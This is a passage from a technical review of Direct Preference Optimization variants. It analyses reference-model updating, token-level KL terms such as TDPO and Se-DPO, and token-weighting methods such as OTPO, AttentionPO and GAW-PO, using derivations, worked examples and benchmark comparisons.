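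Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze partial replacement mathematically. Their reference is a geometric mixture in which the latest policy has a share m and the original reference has the rest. If every round learns the same reward exactly, the policy converges to

`policy ∝ original reference × exp(r / (beta × (1 − m)))`

The long-run beta is therefore the configured beta times (1 − m). Setting m = 0.9 reduces beta to a tenth of its configured value, and full replacement reduces it to zero. TR-DPO's soft update provides no lasting anchor to the SFT model, because it blends the policy into a reference that has already changed, so the SFT model's share soon disappears.

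Chen and colleagues prove that with full replacement and consistent preferences, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked response. With cyclic preferences, where most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can oscillate. Their main proofs concern IPO, but they report similar behavior for DPO. In simulations with preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt, giving the latest policy a larger share led to more concentration or stronger oscillation. They did not train any language models, so the results don't show how many rounds this would take in practice.

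In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it to prefer the latest model's responses to the initial model's. When each round continued from the latest model and used it as the reference, the trait usually persisted or grew stronger, and in some runs it became extreme. When each round instead restarted from the initial model and used that as the reference, the trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second round. The starting policy and the reference changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

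A developer can also limit how far the updates move the reference model. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) tried hard updates every 32 steps with image generators. The reference model drifted until it began to lose its ability to generate images, and the policy then deteriorated too. The paper proposes measuring the reference's divergence from the initial model and freezing the reference once that divergence passes a threshold. After the freeze, training continues as in ordinary DPO, so the policy can still move further from the initial model.

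## Controlling divergence token by token

The methods in earlier sections apply beta and the reference model to whole responses. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the log ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over those tokens:

`log ratio of a response = sum over t of log(policy(y_t | prefix) / reference(y_t | prefix))`

The prefix of a token is the prompt plus the response tokens before it. Because the loss contains only the total, large shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that a pair of three-token responses has these log ratios:

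| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | +4 | −5 | +2 | +1 |
| Rejected | −1 | +3 | −4 | −2 |

The policy makes the preferred response 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, but it makes the first token 55 times as likely and the second about 1/150 as likely. The margin is 3, and it would still be 3 if each token of the preferred response had a log ratio of one third. Shifts of this kind occur in real models, including at the end-of-sequence token in the 2024 beta sweep.

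The reverse KL between the policy and the reference model over whole responses also splits by position. It equals the sum of the reverse KLs between their next-token distributions, averaged over responses that the policy samples. Researchers have tried to use this structure in two ways, by adding a KL term for each position to the loss and by giving each token its own weight.

### Adding sequential KL to the margin

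Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, took the first approach with a method called TDPO. It starts from an objective for choosing the next token z after a given prefix:

`maximize: expected advantage of z − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference), both for the next token`

To define the advantage, let Q(z) be the expected reward if the model chooses z and the reference model writes the rest. The advantage of z is Q(z) minus the average of Q over the reference model's own next tokens. The solution looks like DPO's:

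`policy(z | prefix) = reference(z | prefix) × exp(Q(z) / beta) / Z(prefix)`

This target differs from DPO's, however. Suppose that the reference model earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise after one token, and always earns 0.5 after another. TDPO's solution treats the two tokens alike. At beta 0.1, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first token against the second by 74, because it can also steer the rest of the response towards the reward of 1.

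Z(prefix) causes a difficulty, since two responses have different prefixes once their texts diverge. Zeng and colleagues get around it by working with advantages. The advantages along a response add up to its total reward minus the expected reward for the prompt, and both responses share the prompt. Within each advantage, Z(prefix) appears in Q(z) and in the average of Q, so it cancels. The subtraction leaves one extra term per position, the forward KL from the reference model's next-token distribution to the policy's. If F is the sum of these terms over a response, the loss is

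`loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [Delta − (F(rejected) − F(preferred))])`

The objective therefore penalizes the reverse KL, but the loss contains the forward KL.

This first version, TDPO1, has an awkward property. The loss falls when F(preferred) rises, so training gains by moving the policy away from the reference model along the preferred response. Zeng and colleagues remove that incentive in TDPO2 with a stop-gradient, which makes training treat F(preferred) as a constant. They also scale the KL difference by a number alpha:

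`loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [Delta − alpha × (F(rejected) − constant F(preferred))])`

Training can now lower the loss by raising the margin or by reducing the divergence along the rejected response. Neither change follows from the derivation. Higher values of alpha made the reward harder to improve, so most experiments set alpha to 0.5.

If beta is 0.1, the margin is 50, F(preferred) is 20 and F(rejected) is 60, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.7% in ordinary DPO and 4.7% in TDPO2 with an alpha of 0.5. The difference in F therefore keeps the pair contributing to the gradient for longer. If F were 200 for both responses, the difference would be zero and the weight would return to 0.7%, although the policy would be much further from the reference model. This small weight also scales down the gradient term that reduces F(rejected), whereas an ordinary KL penalty would keep its full strength.

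### What TDPO's KL term measures

F contains more information than the log ratios of the dataset's tokens because it compares the two models' whole next-token distributions, including any probability that has moved to a token found in neither response. The drawback, as with ε-DPO, is that training needs the reference model's full distribution at every position.

The prefixes, however, all come from the dataset. If the reference model had written both responses in every pair, the average of F would estimate the forward KL of whole responses. When other models wrote them, F measures divergence along text that the reference model might rarely produce. F does not measure the reverse KL in either case, because that requires prefixes written by the current policy. If the policy starts opening its responses with a new phrase, F reflects the shift at the first word but not what the policy writes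 afterwards.

The two versions also differ on prefixes that the responses share. Both responses have the same prefixes up to and including the first token that differs, so their contributions to F are the same there. In TDPO1 these contributions cancel completely, so for two one-token responses it is identical to DPO and does nothing to stop probability from leaking to a third response. In TDPO2 they cancel in the value of the loss but not in its gradient, because the stop-gradient blocks only one of them. The remaining gradient pulls the policy towards the reference model, so the practical fix adds a constraint on these prefixes that the derived loss lacks.

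### Results for TDPO

Zeng and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Under DPO, the sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. TDPO2 kept the two closer together, and both versions of TDPO achieved a higher reward than DPO at a given KL. They ran DPO only at a beta of 0.1.

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, repeated the comparison from the same fine-tuned model with 17 betas between 0.01 and 20. Every 100 training steps, they sampled a review for each test prompt and measured the KL of whole responses. TDPO1 reached high rewards at a relatively large KL. TDPO2 had a slightly larger KL than TDPO1 without reaching higher rewards, although it was designed for better KL control. The results could disagree because TDPO2 acts on dataset prefixes, while this test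 used the policy's own samples. Christopoulou and colleagues were also presenting a competing method.

On the HH dialogue data, Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and measured the diversity of its responses by their entropy:

| | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| DPO variant with forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| TDPO1 | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |

TDPO kept the diversity that the forward-KL variant gained, without its loss of accuracy. Later tests on newer models are less favorable. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes guiding DPO with token-level rewards, reports that TDPO scored very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that TDPO scored well below DPO. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 37.7 for TDPO,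 49.0 for DPO and 33.6 before training. They took their DPO settings, but not their TDPO settings, from an earlier search, so tuning could account for some of the gap.

### Weighting one pair of responses

The second approach multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight before adding them up. In the three-token example at beta 0.1, doubling the weight of the last token gives:

| Token weights | Preferred total | Rejected total | Margin | Pull on tokens 1 and 2 | Pull on token 3 |
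|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +1 | −2 | 3 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 1, 1, 2 | +3 | −6 | 9 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 | +2.25 | −4.5 | 6.75 | 0.025 | 0.051 |

The pull is the size of the gradient with respect to a token's log-probability. Doubling the last token's weight increases the margin, which lowers the weight of the whole pair. As a result, the last token's pull rises by only 36%, and the other two tokens lose about a third of theirs. The last row rescales the weights to average one, as several methods do, so that they don't simply act as a larger beta.

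The policy is the same in all three rows, but the loss falls from 0.55 in the first to 0.34 in the second and 0.41 in the third. Token weights, unlike beta, can also reverse the sign of the margin. Doubling the weight of the second token instead would give a margin of −5, and the loss would treat the pair as wrongly ordered.

### A separate beta at each position

Se-DPO presents such weights as a way to control KL. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, replace the single beta with a coefficient beta_t at each position:

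`maximize: expected sum over t of [r_t − beta_t × log(policy / reference)]`

Here r_t is the reward for token t. Solving each position separately gives

`policy(y_t | prefix) = reference(y_t | prefix) × exp(r_t / beta_t) / Z_t`

A smaller beta_t allows a larger shift. Zhao and colleagues define a token's credit as c_t = beta / beta_t, so a high credit stands for a weak KL penalty. The loss multiplies each token's implicit reward by its credit:

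`loss = −log sigmoid(sum of c_t × beta × log ratio, preferred − the same sum, rejected)`

This loss does not follow from the objective. Solving the objective for the reward gives r_t = beta_t × log ratio + beta_t × log Z_t, where beta_t is beta divided by the credit. The loss instead multiplies the log ratio by beta times the credit. If beta is 0.1 and the credit is 2, the coefficient should be 0.05, but the loss uses 0.2.

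Huang and colleagues use a loss of the same form for their method, AttentionPO, but describe a high weight as a stricter KL penalty, which agrees with the algebra. They argue that important tokens need tighter control because they dominate the reward and are the most prone to overoptimization.

As with beta itself, both descriptions have some basis. During training, a highly weighted token gets a larger share of the pair's gradient. The sigmoid that eventually weakens the gradient depends on the whole pair, so it doesn't limit that token in particular. So high-credit tokens will probably move further in a real run, as Zhao and colleagues intend, even though the theory for the optimum implies that they move less.

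### The normalizing terms that do not cancel

Unlike Z(x) in DPO, Z_t depends on the prefix, so it differs between the two responses once their texts differ. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these terms generally don't cancel, and they call their loss a "principled approximation". They treat the remainder as a context-dependent offset. They argue that scaling up all the credits can't make this offset grow, because the credits are bounded and average one within each response. That argument limits one way for the error to increase but doesn't estimate its size.

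The remainder arises because the derivation solves each position without regard to what comes later. Suppose instead that the objective at each position includes V, the best achievable value of the rest of the response:

`beta_t × log ratio = r_t + V(next prefix) − V(current prefix)`

Adding these equations along a response cancels every V except the one for the prompt. Both responses share that V, so the normalizing terms drop out of the comparison. Ordinary DPO uses a constant beta, but the same argument works for a varying beta_t, provided that beta_t depends only on the prefix.

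Se-DPO's credits don't meet that condition, because a token's credit depends on its own log ratio and the rescaling brings in the credits of later tokens. *GAW-PO* has the same problem. It acknowledges in an appendix that its token coefficients are not a consistent function of the prefix across the two responses, and describes its loss as a surrogate with no exact underlying KL-constrained objective.

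### How Se-DPO learns its credits

Zhao and colleagues treat each implicit reward as a noisy estimate of a token's true reward. If the noise is independent across tokens, the credits that minimize the variance of the weighted total, for a fixed amount of signal, are proportional to

`|true reward| / noise variance`

The true reward and the noise variance can't be observed, so the method replaces the first with the size of the implicit reward and the second with the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. In a test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training.

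Dividing one stand-in by the other would give very large credits wherever the entropy is close to zero. Se-DPO therefore passes both stand-ins to a 65-parameter network, which outputs a credit for each token, and then rescales the credits to average one in each response. All credits equal one for roughly the first 4% of training. After that, the network trains alongside the policy on the same loss. One run took 104 minutes, compared with 97 for DPO.

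Training the credits on the preference loss is risky because shifting weight towards tokens that already favor the correct answer lowers the loss without changing the policy. The three-token example shows that this can happen even when the average weight stays at one. The network receives only the size of each implicit reward, not its sign, which limits this shortcut, but tokens that have already moved can still gain credit and then move further. Zhao and colleagues checked for one related problem and found that the final high-credit tokens were not the ones with the noisiest implicit rewards.

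### Results for Se-DPO

The largest gains came with Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a reward model called ArmoRM:

| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6 | – | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Credits frozen after the warmup | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 |
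| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Freezing the credits early removed most of the gain, which supports updating them. But early credits are also poor. In a separate run, only about a third of the tokens that started in the top 20% by credit were still there at the end. Using fixed credits from a finished model would better test whether credits need to change during training.

A test on Llama 3.2 3B is harder to reconcile with the claim that continual updating is important. Switching the credits on halfway through training gave a length-controlled score of 32.5, compared with 32.6 when they were switched on after 4% of training. But the later start lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points.

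Se-DPO's MT-Bench score was lower than the untrained model's. It also fell, to 7.4, when the labels came from a different reward model. The model trained on those labels scored above 9 on writing and the humanities but only 3.9 on mathematics, 4.5 on reasoning and 4.6 on coding. Training may therefore have improved open-ended chat while weakening other skills.

The DPO baseline also looks weak. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, trained the same Llama model with DPO on data made by the same recipe. Their model's length-controlled score was 48.1, slightly above Se-DPO's 47.4, and its raw score rose 29 points over the untrained model, compared with 20 for Se-DPO. The evaluations differed, so this comparison is rough, but a better-tuned DPO run could plausibly match Se-DPO.

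### Other sources of token weights

Four other methods get their weights from other sources. SparsePO, by Christopoulou and colleagues, trains small networks to produce masks from the reference model's internal activations, and many of the mask entries are exactly zero. One mask multiplies the log ratios and another multiplies a KL term at each position. On the film reviews with GPT-2 Large, a simpler variant that computes its mask directly from the activations achieved higher reward than DPO at moderate KL.

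Li and colleagues' OTPO matches the tokens of the two responses by the similarity of their internal representations, and gives more weight to tokens with close counterparts. It does the matching with optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. AttentionPO prompts the initial model to judge which response is better and records the attention from its one-token verdict to each token. GAW-PO changes only the weights of rejected tokens. It computes the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely and compares it with the gradients for preferred responses. If they point the same way, making the token less likely would probably damage something useful, so GAW-PO lowers the token's weight.

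| Method | Model | Measure | DPO | With token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| AttentionPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| GAW-PO | Olmo 3 7B | Average of 11 benchmarks | 41.0 | 42.0 |

These methods emphasize different tokens. OTPO gives more weight to content the two responses share, on the theory that this content is more likely to answer the question. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that support the preferred one. These tokens are often part of correct content that both responses contain. AttentionPO gives its highest weights to words such as "Yes", "No" and "doesn". In the Llama 3 Instruct data, its highest-weighted token in a preferred response typically has about 33 times the average weight.

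Some of the gains have little to do with choosing the right tokens. OTPO gives both responses the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one. When Li and colleagues kept those totals but weighted all tokens within a response equally, the score was 52.6. Correcting for length therefore accounts for about 85% of OTPO's gain over DPO. The raw win rate fell from 51.5 to 47.6. AttentionPO's gain did not carry over to a Llama 3 model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, where its length-controlled score was 21.6, compared with 22.9 for DPO.

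GAW-PO's one-point advantage over DPO is confounded by the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the DPO baseline. In a separate sweep that used the higher rate for both methods, they performed similarly at large betas, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison.

That sweep found a much larger difference at small betas. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost nearly all its performance at 0.002, whereas GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell and averaged 47.8 at 0.002. In two control runs at that beta, giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the mean under GAW-PO, produced an average score of 45.7, and random weights produced 44.5. Much of the stability therefore comes from weakening the penalty on rejected responses as a whole. Choosing the tokens by gradient adds about two points, more than half of them from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+.

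Computing the gradients took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although later runs can reuse the weights. A developer who wants only the stability could start with the uniform weight, which requires no extra compute.

### Controlling divergence or reassigning credit

Most of these methods change which tokens receive the training signal. The difference between doing this and controlling divergence is clearest when SparsePO uses one mask for both. Christopoulou and colleagues describe a low weight as freeing a token from the KL penalty. But a zero in the shared mask also removes that token's log ratio from the loss, so training neither pushes the token's probability away from the reference model's nor holds it close. The probability can still change, because all positions share the same model parameters.

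Even an explicit KL term does not necessarily act as a penalty. TDPO subtracts the rejected response's KL minus the preferred response's KL. SparsePO swaps the order of this difference and uses the reverse KL instead of the forward KL. The two losses therefore reward divergence on different responses, and neither penalizes it on both. The signs depend on whether the derivation averages the value of the next token under the reference model or under the policy.

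The uniform weights in the *GAW-PO* control restrain the policy, though they don't limit KL directly. If both responses lose 100 nats of log-probability, a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token makes the margin fall by 51 nats and the loss rise. This discourages the policy from making both responses less likely, much as AdaDPO's unequal coefficients do, and could explain why such small betas became usable, but it doesn't determine how the remaining probability is distributed among other responses.

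Only the TDPO and SparsePO experiments measured KL, both on film reviews with GPT-2 Large. SparsePO's learned masks produced a wider range of KL than any baseline, with many policies at the high end, so its results are evidence of flexibility more than control. Zhao and colleagues describe their credits as KL budgets for individual tokens but don't report the KL of any trained model. The main evidence for OTPO and AttentionPO is win rates, and for GAW-PO, benchmark accuracy.

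To check whether a token's weight works as a KL budget, a developer would need to sample responses from the trained policy, compute the KL at each position and see whether it varies with the weights as intended. This is possible with methods such as Se-DPO, which can assign weights to the tokens of any response. AttentionPO and OTPO define a token's weight only in relation to a competing response, so a response sampled on its own has no token weights to compare with its KL.
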